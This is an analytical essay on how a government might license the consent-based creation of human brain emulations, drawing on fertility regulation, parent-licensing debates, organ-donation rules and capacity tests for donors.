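# Licensing conditions for creating human brain emulations by consent

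## Brain emulation, bans on sentient machines and the consent exception

A brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave, and perhaps to feel, as that brain did. Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's, but neuroscientists know roughly what steps it would take. A working human emulation might be able to suffer. Several philosophers and campaigners want governments to ban or postpone the creation of sentient machines, and most of their arguments also apply to emulations. A consent exception to such a ban would permit the emulation of people who agreed to be emulated. It would probably operate through a licence, which the authority could issue with conditions and later revoke.

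### Making an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A model that matches the outputs in any other way is a simulation, however lifelike it is. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

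The work would start while the donor, the person whose brain is to be emulated, was still alive. Researchers would record the activity of as many neurons as they could, to learn how the cells behave and to have data for testing the finished model. Technicians would then fix the brain chemically to preserve its structure, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software would follow every neuron from section to section, and human proofreaders would correct its mistakes. The result would be a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which. Modellers would turn the diagram into equations. The simplest equations treat a neuron as a unit that adds up its inputs and fires past a threshold, while more elaborate ones track the ion channels in its membrane. The modellers would adjust the unknown quantities until the model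 reproduced the recordings, then run it, preferably with a real or virtual body that it could sense and move.

Mapping at this resolution destroys the brain, so with present methods a human donor would be dead before the emulation ran (a "destructive scan"). Nobody can record every neuron in a living mammal's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that to stay extremely hard for the foreseeable future. A human model would therefore have to infer much of each cell's behaviour from its connections and chemistry, which they count as an unsolved problem. The emulation might be wrong in ways nobody could check, because the donor's brain would no longer exist.

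### How far the work has got

The largest complete brain map, by number of neurons, is a fruit fly's. In September 2026 a collaboration between Google and the Janelia Research Campus, an American laboratory, published the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* puts at more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Only samples of mammal brains have been mapped. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest dense map of mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, the junctions between neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and when they wrote, proofreaders had finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first wiring map of a worm to around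 $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. But images of a whole human brain would fill at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes).

Brain simulations have reached a much larger scale than brain maps because they can use estimated wiring. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, that ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku in 2025. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the human total, on 11.2 million processor cores in Shenzhen. Their program saves memory by recomputing synapses as needed instead of storing them. They took the layout from magnetic resonance imaging, which cannot show single neurons, and generated individual connections to fit it, so the wiring is not a copy of any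 particular person's.

A dispute in March 2026 showed how easily people can mistake a limited brain model for an uploaded brain. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom and then ate, and its chief executive appeared to confirm online that the company had uploaded a fly. The company's later technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), described a more modest result. The brain model had about 140,000 very simple neurons with connections taken from a real fly, but it largely lacked learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. A handful of its neurons steered a virtual body whose own controllers had already learned to walk and groom. The Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit, objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that such a body can make almost any signal look like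 fly behaviour, even the output of a random number generator. Within about two weeks, The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* supported that objection by reporting on a network derived from a worm's connectome that could also drive a fly's body.

The Carboncopies Foundation wants to judge an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as the original's and whether it has one individual's memories. A regulator who had to certify that an emulation was a copy of its donor would need a similar test, but there is no agreed one. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the field's main problems.

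Forecasts for human brain emulation are distant and imprecise. The summary sheet *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) predicts emulations of animals with under a million neurons within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and human emulation in a decade or more, at a cost of ten billion dollars or more. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a collection of views from MIT neuroscientists, just mapping a mouse brain is estimated to take another 10 to 15 years. There is reason for caution about all these dates because, as contributor Davy Deng notes, nobody has managed to emulate the brain activity of the worm *C. elegans* from its wiring, even though the complete wiring of its roughly 300 neurons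 is well established.

### What software allows that a body does not

At any instant, a running emulation would consist of a very long list of numbers recording the state of every model neuron and synapse. The computer would update the list in small time steps. Most of what is ethically new about emulation comes from what people can do with such a list.

Anyone with access to an emulation can copy it. Both copies would remember the same childhood and signing the same consent form, and they would begin to differ as soon as they had different experiences. Pausing an emulation means that the computer stops updating the emulation's state. The emulation would not notice the pause until it restarted and checked the time. Restoring an emulation means loading an earlier saved version. This would bring it back after a hardware failure, but would also erase whatever it had experienced since the save,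 including any complaint it had made.

Editing means changing the numbers directly. Nobody knows how to remove a chosen memory or install a chosen loyalty this way, but crude alterations don't require that knowledge. The freedom to intervene is a large part of why brain models attract scientists. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), a philosophical paper on the conflict between controlling AI and treating it well, cites researchers who simulated the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease and remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike those on living patients, have no limits. That attitude is harmless enough when applied to a simplified network, but it would be alarming if applied to an emulation of a person.

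The last difference is speed, because an emulation's subjective time, the time it experiences, depends on how fast the computer runs. If it ran at, for illustration, a hundred times normal speed, an emulation left alone over a one-week holiday would experience nearly two years alone. Early emulations would more likely run slowly, since Zanichelli and colleagues report that running even simplified models of mammal brains in real time strains the memory and internal connections of present computers.

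### Proposals to ban or postpone sentient machines

In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the best-known call for a ban, proposing a global moratorium until 2050 on "synthetic phenomenology", his term for artificial conscious experience. It would forbid research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He worries that people could multiply suffering in machines before they understood what they had done.

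In 2024 writers in the effective altruism movement made a broader case for prevention. They argued that anyone may now create a sentient program, own it and treat it as they like, and that factory farming suggests businesses would treat beings that cannot protest effectively badly. Their strongest argument is that a society can lift a ban later but cannot easily undo an industry or a population of sentient programs. Critics answered that only the more scrupulous developers would comply, and that a researcher who suspected a system was suffering would have a motive to hide it. They also doubted that states could enforce a long ban without intrusive surveillance of computing, and asked how a law could forbid something that nobody knows how to identify. That last objection has less force against a ban on emulation. It may be impossible for now to determine whether a chatbot is sentient, but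 an inspector could at least investigate whether somebody has scanned a human brain and is running the result.

More recent essays treat prevention as temporary. *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* sorts the possible conditions for ending it into four classes. The risks might fall far enough, or technology might supply something new, such as tools that reliably monitor a digital mind's welfare. Experts might come to agree on which systems have minds and what is good for them. Or society might change, through democratic support or new protective institutions. A follow-up from 2026, *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, answers its own question with a no. It suggests taxes and legal liability that rise with the likelihood that a system matters morally, compulsory evaluations, and graded licences. A developer seeking a licence might have to offer exit rights,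 keep the system's files instead of deleting them, and hold welfare interviews. (The philosopher Jonathan Birch has also proposed licensing for this area.)

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, says in its Pro-Human AI Declaration that AI systems "should not be designed such that they deserve personhood." Some read this principle, titled "No AI Personhood", as a ban on sentient AI. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, a commentary on the declaration, infers that developers should avoid making sentient AI because anything sentient would deserve personhood. That inference is debatable, since most legal systems accept that animals are sentient without treating them as persons. The principle also fits emulation awkwardly, because the makers of an emulation would be copying a mind rather than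 designing one.

The public seems to support a ban. In a 2023 survey of US adults by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, 69% supported a global ban on developing sentience in robots and AI. The question did not cover volunteers who want a digital copy of themselves, so the figure is weak evidence about an exception for them. Specialists are more divided. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people with relevant expertise whether a moratorium on digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad. Answers were mixed but leaned slightly towards good. Supporters wanted time to prepare, while opponents feared that a delay would only mean the first digital minds arrived when more was at stake. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who already think the subject is important. The same respondents thought brain simulations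 were the kind of software most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but expected machine-learning systems to become capable of it first, which may explain why so few of the proposals address emulation.

None of these proposals contains a consent exception. Metzinger's demand and the personhood principle make no allowance for willing donors, the four classes of exit condition do not include donor consent, and the graded licences in the 2026 essay are for AI developers. There is no obvious statute to draw on either. Caviola and Saad knew of no government or international body with a plan for digital minds, and the laws in some US states that deny AI legal personhood concern its legal status rather than its creation. The exception is therefore hypothetical, and its conditions have to come partly from proposals about AI in general and partly from institutions that handle comparable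 decisions about human beings.

A consent exception would also conflict with the logic of provisional prevention, under which a ban lasts until exit conditions are met and the world is safe for digital minds. One person could consent tomorrow, with none of those conditions met. A licence would then have to give a single emulation the safety that meeting the exit conditions would give all digital minds.

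### Donor, emulation and holder

In this section, the donor is the person whose brain is scanned. The emulation is the running mind that results, which may be a different person from the donor. The holder is whoever controls the hardware, files and access keys the emulation depends on. Suppose a dying woman signs a contract with a storage company, and forty years later, after a change of owner, the company starts two copies of her. The donor is dead, there are two emulations, and the holder is a company whose current owner she never dealt with.

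Many people who hope for emulation would dispute the division between the first two. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) asked people who work on preserving bodies and brains whether emulation could be genuine revival. The most common answer was that it mostly or fully could, though the respondents have a professional stake in the question. The survey also notes that someone who expects to be the emulation has more reason to worry about a mind running on an operating system that another party controls.

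A definition of emulation can also include minds that are not copies of anyone who consented. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* describes a hypothetical emulation, "Emma", that a company builds by averaging the brain scans of thousands of eager volunteers, and that begins in a barely coherent state. Every donor consented, but Emma is not a copy of any of them. Drafters of a consent exception would have to specify whether it covers her, and it should not cover her if it is an exception for having *oneself* emulated.

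The donor's agreement is the reason for making an exception at all, but it may neither bind the emulation nor protect it. If the emulation is a different person, then the donor has consented on behalf of somebody else, and ordinarily nobody can sign away another adult's freedom. If it is the same person, it still has to live in circumstances that the donor could only guess at, and people may usually change their minds about an arrangement once they are in it. After a destructive scan there is no donor left to object or to withdraw. Nor does a signature restrain the holder, who can copy, pause or edit the emulation whatever the donor had in mind. Consent at most removes one objection to starting the emulation, and the proposed conditions are meant to deal with what it leaves open. There are six:

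1. Checks on the donor, to establish before the scan that the person has capacity (the ability to understand, weigh and communicate this particular decision), knows what is involved and is under no pressure.
2. Ratification, the emulation's own approval, once it is running, of having been created and of continuing.
3. A welfare floor, a level of wellbeing and living conditions below which the licence forbids the emulation to fall.
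4. Exit, the emulation's power to pause, leave its work, move to another holder or end its existence.
5. Independent oversight of how the holder treats the emulation.
6. Limits on who may be a holder, and on what a holder may do with the files.

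## What a licence can do that a ban or a voluntary code cannot

A licence is permission to do something that is otherwise illegal. The authority that issues it vets applicants, monitors the ones it accepts, and can fine them or withdraw the licence if they break the conditions. Vetting keeps out some unsuitable applicants, monitoring catches some of those who got through, and the threat of a penalty gives the rest a reason to comply.

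The alternatives to a licence lack some of these parts. A ban has penalties, but it leaves no approved holders to inspect, only illegal ones to find. A voluntary code may describe good treatment well, and conscientious companies may follow it, but a company that never signs it breaks no rule. A private contract between donor and holder can be strict, and a court would enforce it if somebody sued. After a destructive scan, though, the donor is dead, and the emulation never signed the contract, may have no standing in court, and runs on the defendant's computers. A licensing authority can act without waiting for a lawsuit.

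A licensing scheme also includes a ban, because a licence has little effect unless running an emulation without one is an offence. A country that adopted the consent exception would therefore still have to look for secret emulations, as a country with a complete ban would.

### Power over someone who cannot leave

In *Sims and Vulnerability*, the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski (2022) sets out when it would be acceptable to create a mind that is at somebody else's mercy. He borrows a definition from another philosopher, Nicholas Vrousalis. B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something it needs to flourish, B can get it only from A, and A is free to withhold it. Chomanski calls this extreme vulnerability and treats each part of the definition as a matter of degree. B is less vulnerable if it has more independent suppliers, if the thing it lacks matters less, or if rules limit A's freedom to refuse.

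An emulation on one company's servers would be close to the extreme on every part of the definition. It would need computing power to exist, it could get that power only from the holder, and without legal protection the holder could switch it off at will. The proposed conditions address the last two points. A right to move to another holder adds suppliers, and a welfare floor limits the holder's discretion, but no condition can remove an emulation's need for computing power. Chomanski compares an emulation's position to a very small child's, except that the emulation has an adult's mind and may never outgrow its dependence.

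Adults make themselves vulnerable when they marry or board a plane. Chomanski replies that people can generally survive without a particular friend or lover, and that a passenger chooses to fly, whereas an emulation cannot consent to anything before it exists. The consent exception weakens the point about choice, but only if the emulation is the same person as the donor. Even then, a passenger is vulnerable for only a few hours, while an emulation's vulnerability may last much longer. Chomanski mostly assumes that the emulation is a new person, but concedes in a footnote that the problem would be easier if emulation preserved identity, because donors could arrange their own protection in advance.

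He then uses two imaginary cases to test whether such vulnerability makes creation wrong. In both, a genie offers a man called Balthasar the chance to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, into a child with good prospects. The child will have a permanent, indestructible implant that lets Balthasar, and nobody else, change the person's moods, intelligence and personality by remote control, or kill them. In GENIE 1, everybody in Balthasar's world always does what justice requires. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for the genie to make the offer and for Balthasar to accept it, without any vetting or monitoring, because nobody will abuse the implant. In GENIE 2, people are thoroughly selfish and often enjoy cruelty. He thinks it is wrong to make or accept the offer there, and that new institutions would not help, since equally cruel people would run them.

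The implant is the same in both worlds, and only people's behaviour differs. Chomanski concludes that the morality of making somebody this vulnerable depends largely on how the people who gain power over them are likely to use it. Real people fall somewhere between those in the two worlds. Most would not set out to hurt an emulation, but they might neglect it when its interests conflicted with their own, or harm it through ignorance. Rules therefore have to make it in holders' interest to treat emulations decently. Regulators and inspectors need oversight too, because they are no more virtuous than holders.

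Some philosophers would reject the verdict on GENIE 1. In the republican tradition associated with Philip Pettit, it is bad to live under another person's arbitrary power even if that person is kind. Hadsell (2026), in *Why (and How) States Protect Children*, applies similar reasoning to parents, holding that even benevolent parents dominate their children unless a public authority can enforce the children's rights. If Chomanski is right, a licensing authority that reliably picked kind holders would have done most of its job, but if the republicans are right, an emulation also needs rights that somebody can enforce against those holders.

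### The case against both extremes

Chomanski rejects complete freedom to create emulations because it would let corrupt people gain unchecked power over others. He also rejects a complete ban, because it would sacrifice any benefits and might leave the business to unscrupulous people on a black market. He first suggests licensing as a middle course, backed by monitoring and punishment, but ends up preferring competition between protection agencies to any central authority.

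The paper makes the black-market argument only in passing, and another part of the paper counts against it. Chomanski expects emulation to take so much equipment and so many staff that secrecy would be difficult, and suggests investigators could look for unusual energy use. If the first human emulation costs ten billion dollars or more, criminals are unlikely to make it. Copying a finished emulation would be far cheaper, so an illegal trade in stolen copies is a more realistic danger. The victims would struggle to get help, because anyone who reported their treatment would be admitting to a crime. But licensing would not prevent this trade, and might encourage it, because licensed holders would have files worth stealing. The argument gives some support to licensing over a ban that many people are determined to break, but much less over one that is cheap to enforce.

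### Birch's licence and the run-ahead principle

Birch (2024) proposes licensing in *The Edge of Sentience* out of a concern about sentient AI in general. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is good enough to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. Under his Proposal 26, a company would need a licence to try to create an artificial sentience candidate, or to do work with even a small risk of creating one. To get the licence, it would have to sign up to a code of good practice, and help pay for writing one if necessary. Signing up to the code would therefore be a condition of doing the work rather than a voluntary promise.

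Birch is tentative about what the code should contain. Companies might have to explain in writing how the benefits of their work could balance the risks, and an independent panel would assess the explanation. Companies would also immediately make public any behaviour that scientists would regard as a marker of sentience in an animal, and disclose how many candidates they were creating and of what type. His model is animal research in the UK, where scientists may not experiment on sentient animals entirely in secret but panel members must keep what they learn confidential. He expects technology companies to resist this much openness, and thinks governments should be strong enough to insist on it.

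Birch slightly prefers this scheme to Metzinger's moratorium. He accepts that some kind of moratorium is probably the safest option and wants it to stay under discussion. He objects that it would sacrifice real benefits and that its scope is hard to define, since it would either miss the large language models that have caused most of the debate or cover nearly the whole AI industry. Neuron-by-neuron emulation is one of his own examples of work with a clear path to a sentience candidate, so his case for licensing emulation rests mainly on the benefits. The benefits he mentions, such as replacing experiments on living animals, come mostly from emulating animals and do little to justify emulating people.

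Under Proposal 25, the run-ahead principle, regulation of sentient AI should always be ahead of what current technology alone would justify, and should take account of where the technology could credibly go. Birch fears that the first sentient AI could arrive as suddenly as the atomic bomb did for everyone outside the Manhattan Project. The principle supports drafting conditions for human emulation now, even if the first emulation is decades away. Birch would leave democratic processes, such as citizens' assemblies, to decide how strict those conditions should be.

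Birch's suggested code does not take the system's own views into account, presumably because an insect-like program could not express any. An emulation of an adult could be asked what it thought of its situation, so a consent licence can require more than his code does.

### Licensing parents

Philosophers have argued for decades about licensing parents, who also have great power over people who did not ask to exist. In *Licensing Parents*, LaFollette (1980) proposes that the state should license an activity if it can harm other people, doing it safely takes competence, and there is a reasonably reliable test of that competence. He argues that raising children meets these conditions as clearly as driving or surgery does. His licence would exclude only people likely to abuse or neglect their children, because there are no agreed criteria for identifying the best parents. People who failed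 could get help and apply again.

Like a driving test, the test would not have to be perfect. LaFollette says in a footnote that a fairly rough test is good enough if the activity could do great harm and the restriction is minor, but that the test should be extremely accurate if the harm is small and the restriction heavy. He reports that a short questionnaire at Nashville General Hospital put 20% of the people interviewed in a high-risk group. A year later, major breakdowns between parent and child were four to five times as common in that group as among low-risk families. He also calculates that adoptive parents, whom agencies investigate before placing a child, were a fifth as likely to commit abuse as biological parents. That is weak evidence for vetting, since people who choose to adopt may differ from other parents even before they are vetted.

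Holding an emulation clearly requires competence and could do harm, but there is no test for identifying a good holder. Nobody has held an emulation, so no records link an applicant's history to their later conduct. LaFollette thought researchers could develop such a test for parents by assessing a large group and seeing who later mistreated their children. An equivalent study of holders would require a population of emulations, some of which would suffer during the study.

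His sliding scale helps a little. Refusing a company's application to hold emulations loses the company some business, while approving a bad one could be disastrous, so rough checks on its finances, security and past conduct might be enough. A dying person who sees emulation as the only chance of survival has far more to lose from a mistaken refusal, so the checks on donors would have to be more accurate than those on companies.

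Christopher Freiman responded in 2022 to the proposal to license parents by arguing that good standards of competence may exist in principle, but politics would often determine which standards the state used. Chomanski quotes him and predicts the same for emulation, particularly if creating emulations brings money or prestige, because people who stood to gain would try to control the licensing body. LaFollette had answered a related objection, that officials would fail applicants whose views they disliked, by pointing to appeals and repeat applications. These can correct for a biased examiner but not a biased standard, because the appeal panel would have to apply the same standard.

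A standard can also widen for well-meant reasons. Kianpour (2023), in *The Kids Aren't Alright*, would deny parental licences to people whose racism, sexism or homophobia seriously impairs their ability to care about some groups. The aim is to protect children, but officials would have to examine applicants' moral and political beliefs. An emulation authority would face similar temptations, such as approving only donors whose opinions it thought worth preserving.

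These dangers are serious faults in vetting, but an authority that dropped it and acted only against proven abuse would rely entirely on evidence that the holder could destroy. A holder could load a version of the emulation saved before the abuse, erasing the victim's memory of it. Kianpour notes that defenders of private parenting want the state to intervene only after a parent has abused or neglected a child. That approach may not work well for children either, since Chomanski cites several studies that found no effect of mandatory reporting and child-protection investigations on children's wellbeing.

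### A regulator that licenses the creation of people

The UK already licenses one way of creating people. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* established the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) and regulates the creation of human embryos outside the body. Clinics need a licence for in vitro fertilisation (IVF), for insemination with donated sperm, and for storing eggs, sperm and embryos, and researchers need one to work on human embryos. The authority can vary, suspend or revoke a licence, and the Act as first passed let licence holders appeal to the authority and then to the courts.

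HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026) counts 136 active clinics and research establishments. The authority inspects licensed centres every two years and carried out 92 inspections in the year to March 2026. Its staff of 88 processed 1,064 incident reports from clinics, including near misses. Some procedures need separate approval even at a licensed clinic, and that year the authority approved 84 new conditions for embryo testing. Clinics cannot treat the authority's code of practice as voluntary. In the 2009 edition of the *Code of Practice*, HFEA reserved the right to take action against any centre that did not comply.

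Before most kinds of treatment, a clinic must consider the welfare of any child who may be born as a result and of any other child the birth may affect. The original law mentioned a child's "need for a father". *Assessing Child Welfare Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act* (Lee, Macvarish and Sheldon, 2012) describes the criticism that this wording unfairly denied treatment to certain groups of patients. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* replaced it with a need for "supportive parenting". Separately, the HFEA stopped requiring clinics to check routinely with a patient's family doctor or to consider "broader social factors", according to the Progress Educational Trust.

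This history partly supports Freiman. The 1990 wording put one view of the proper family into a welfare test, and it stayed there for 18 years. But Parliament corrected it after patients and researchers complained. Emulations would find it harder to win such a correction because they would probably have no vote and might be unable to speak in public without the holder's help. Another weakness of the British check as a model is that the clinic carries it out, so a business that earns money from treatment decides whether there is a reason to refuse it. For emulation, somebody other than the holder should make that decision.

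A better feature to copy is the "person responsible", the individual named on every licence to supervise the work. Under the 1990 Act, that person must make sure that the staff are suitable, the equipment is proper, and the clinic keeps and disposes of eggs, sperm and embryos correctly. The HFEA must approve each appointment, and candidates need the right qualifications and experience and must pass a test. If the person responsible suddenly cannot do the job, the licence holder must inform the HFEA as soon as possible. The dying woman in the earlier example could not have foreseen who would own her storage company forty years later. Under a similar rule, a new owner would need the regulator's approval to change who was responsible for her emulation.

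About 85% of the HFEA's funding comes from licence fees, treatment fees and bank interest, and its income fell in 2025-26 largely because clinics carried out fewer treatments. This is a warning for an emulation regulator, because a regulator funded this way does better when the industry grows. The HFEA also says that the law has not kept pace with scientific and social change, although ministers already have a limited power to extend legal terms such as "embryo" as science develops. An emulation statute would need a broader power of the same kind, because Parliament would be writing it before anyone knew how emulations worked.

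The comparison with fertility treatment holds only until birth. A child conceived at a clinic goes home, and from then on doctors, teachers and neighbours may notice if something is wrong. An emulation would stay on the licence holder's machines for as long as it existed, so the authority would regulate its whole life as well as its creation. Inspection every two years would also be far too rare for a fast emulation. One running a hundred times faster than normal, as in the earlier illustration, would live through two centuries between visits.

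### Two tests for every condition

The weaknesses of these schemes suggest two tests for each condition in an emulation licence. The tests are not taken from any published proposal.

1. Can someone who does not depend on the holder verify that the holder is meeting the condition?
2. Could the condition leave an emulation worse off than it would be without that condition?

Under the first test, someone can be dependent on the holder without being on its payroll. An auditor who sees only the records the holder supplies is dependent, however honest. So is the emulation, because the holder can edit it before an interview. Funding can also make a regulator dependent, especially if it has few licence holders. The HFEA could lose the fees from one of its 136 establishments without much trouble, while an authority with only two licensed holders might hesitate to close either. A condition that fails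 this test may still be useful, since a whistleblower could reveal a breach and a court could then punish it, but an emulation's safety should not rely on it.

The second test compares how the same emulation would fare under two licences that differ only in the condition. Suppose an authority fined licence holders for every recorded episode of distress. The easiest way to avoid the fine might be to stop keeping records, or to edit the emulation so that it no longer showed distress. Either would be worse for the emulation than having no fine.

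Improving a condition on one test can also make it worse on the other. If a licence holder had to record an emulation's entire mental state and send it to the authority, verification would be much easier, but the emulation would have no private thoughts. Anders Sandberg, a pioneer of the ethics of brain emulation whom Chomanski quotes, wanted strict privacy protection for emulations, and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on.

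## Checking that the donor is capable, informed and independent

An assessor checks the donor before the scan, while the donor is a living adult who can talk in private. This condition is easier to verify than any that applies to a running emulation, because the assessor does not need the holder's computers, files or permission. Knowing what to look for is harder, since nobody has yet had to decide whether to consent to emulation.

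### Testing capacity

Clinicians usually divide capacity into four abilities, which *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease* describes for patients choosing a treatment. Understanding means grasping what the condition and the treatment are, including the benefits and risks. Appreciation means accepting that this information applies to oneself. Reasoning means comparing the alternatives, anticipating how they would affect everyday life, and reaching a choice that follows from one's own explanation. The fourth ability is expressing a choice clearly. All four concern a particular decision, so someone might have the capacity to consent to a blood test but not to a destructive scan.

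The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR) is an interview that tests these abilities in people who may join a study. The interviewer explains the study, then asks questions about it and scores each answer from 0 to 2. *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people* describes a version in which thirteen of the questions test understanding. The interview takes about 20 minutes, according to *Promoting successful participation of people living with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias*, and has no pass mark. Interviewers use the scores to guide their own judgement.

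For emulation, the interviewer might ask what will happen to the donor's body on the day of the scan (understanding), whether the donor believes it will really happen to them (appreciation), and why they prefer being scanned now to waiting another five years (reasoning). These questions are invented, but researchers already adapt the MacCAT-CR to each study. *Assessing children's competence to consent in research by a standardized tool* cites a review of 23 instruments which found that the MacArthur interviews had the most empirical support. The interviews are still not objective measurements, since the result depends on how the clinician judges the answers. Somebody other than a laboratory that is short of donors should therefore decide how good an answer must be.

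### What the donor would have to understand

At a minimum, a donor would have to understand four things:

- **A destructive scan kills.** The donor will not wake up in the body that went into the laboratory, whatever happens afterwards.
- **The emulation may be someone else.** It may remember the donor's life and answer to the donor's name, and the donor may still have died.
- **The holder may copy the emulation or run it for centuries.** Even enthusiasts disagree about what copying involves. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* notes that some of them regard every copy as a new person whose deletion would be a death, while others think people may delete copies as long as the memories survive somewhere.
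- **Early versions may be defective.** An emulation could have missing memories, a changed personality or constant pain, and there would be no brain left to scan again.

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) also raise the loss of privacy in *Uploading Brain into Computer*. An emulation would contain all the donor's secrets and whatever the donor knew about friends and family, and the project's staff might be able to read all of this. Feygin and colleagues suggest that a project may need informed consent from close relatives too. That seems fair to the relatives, but it would let even an estranged relative veto the donor's decision.

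Most of these points are easy to test because they have right answers, but well-informed people disagree about whether the emulation would be the donor. The biostasis survey was sent to 46 practitioners, and 22 replied. Asked to imagine an emulation of themselves, made as well as possible, thirteen (59%) mostly or fully expected it to be a genuine revival with continuity of experience, and three (14%) leaned that way. One (5%) was unsure, one (5%) leaned against, and four (18%) mostly or fully expected that it would not be revival. The sample is tiny, but the survey's report also cites a poll in which about half of cryonicists, people who hope to survive by having their bodies frozen, thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. Philosophers are split too. When asked about a teletransporter, which destroys a person and builds a duplicate elsewhere, 40.1% called it death and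 35.2% called it survival.

This disagreement makes the usual test of appreciation hard to apply. A patient who refuses to believe a clear diagnosis of cancer fails the test for being wrong about a fact. A donor who expects to wake up inside a computer may also be wrong, but most of the surveyed practitioners would agree with them. An assessor cannot reasonably fail people for holding either view. It would be better to ask whether donors accept that their view might be mistaken, and whether they would still want the scan if it were. Some would say yes, because they want to leave something of themselves behind for their children or for science. Others would realise that they had been treating the scan as a medical treatment and were not prepared to die for a copy.

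Cerullo (2016), in *The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation*, avoids the problem by assuming that the person is already convinced that identity and consciousness will continue. He argues that preserving the brain for later emulation is then a life-saving procedure, which standard medical ethics would entitle people to choose unless it seriously harmed society. The argument works fairly well for preservation after death, the case he considers, because a donor who is wrong about identity was dead anyway and loses little. But if a laboratory scans someone who could have lived another thirty years, and that person is wrong about identity, they lose those years.

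### Whether anyone can be informed about it

Even a donor who understood every disclosed fact would not know what it is like to be an emulation. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* that people with this kind of ignorance cannot decide rationally by the ordinary method of imagining each future and picking the one they would prefer. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned without having them, and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a first child. Prospective parents cannot accurately imagine how parenthood will feel to them, and it may change their priorities.

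Emulation seems to be an extreme case of consenting to an unfamiliar experience, because a donor cannot rehearse having no body, meeting a copy of themselves or living at a hundred times normal speed. Feygin and colleagues concede that no one can be truly prepared for the exposure involved and that no one can list every risk, but they still want a guarantee of informed consent. These positions are compatible only if a donor can give informed consent without knowing what the experience is like.

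To give informed consent in medicine, a kidney donor must be able to describe the operation and its risks, but need not know how it feels to live with one kidney. Otherwise nobody could consent to a first operation of any kind. This partly answers Paul's problem, but surgeons can tell kidney donors what happened to thousands of earlier donors. The first emulation donors would lack statistics as well as experience, so assessors could test only whether the donors understood how little anyone knew.

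Later donors could ask existing emulations what their lives are like. Their testimony would help, much as talking to parents helps people thinking of having children, but a holder could pause the unhappy emulations and let visitors meet only the contented ones. Donors would need to talk to emulations the holder had not chosen.

Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like, rather than because they expect to enjoy it. That would be a sensible reason for a curious donor who survived as the emulation. But if the emulation were someone else, the donor's curiosity would not justify subjecting that person to the experience.

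A dying donor can answer that the alternative is death, so ignorance about life as an emulation may seem a weak reason to refuse. But the life of a defective or badly treated emulation might be worse than no life at all. The strength of the donor's answer therefore depends on the welfare floor and on exit, and a donor cannot be properly informed without knowing what the licence guarantees on both.

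Feygin and colleagues suggest giving applicants a long time to prepare. After written applications and psychological tests, shortlisted applicants would live with one another and the research team for as long as the project could afford. Researchers would teach them about the consequences, and anyone could withdraw. Long preparation would probably produce better decisions than a 20-minute interview, but the donor would be living among people who want the scan to go ahead.

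### Independence, and two checks on organ donors

A donor's decision is independent if it is free of influence from the laboratory, the future holder and anyone else who gains from the scan. They could influence a donor by offering money, controlling the donor's job or housing, or being the donor's only source of information. An assessor should also be independent of these parties.

The idea of using an outside assessor comes from organ donation rather than proposals about emulation. It fits well because British law treats living organ donation much as a consent exception would treat emulation. The Human Tissue Authority's *Code F* (2023) explains that removing an organ from a living person for transplantation is an offence even with consent, unless the authority approves it.

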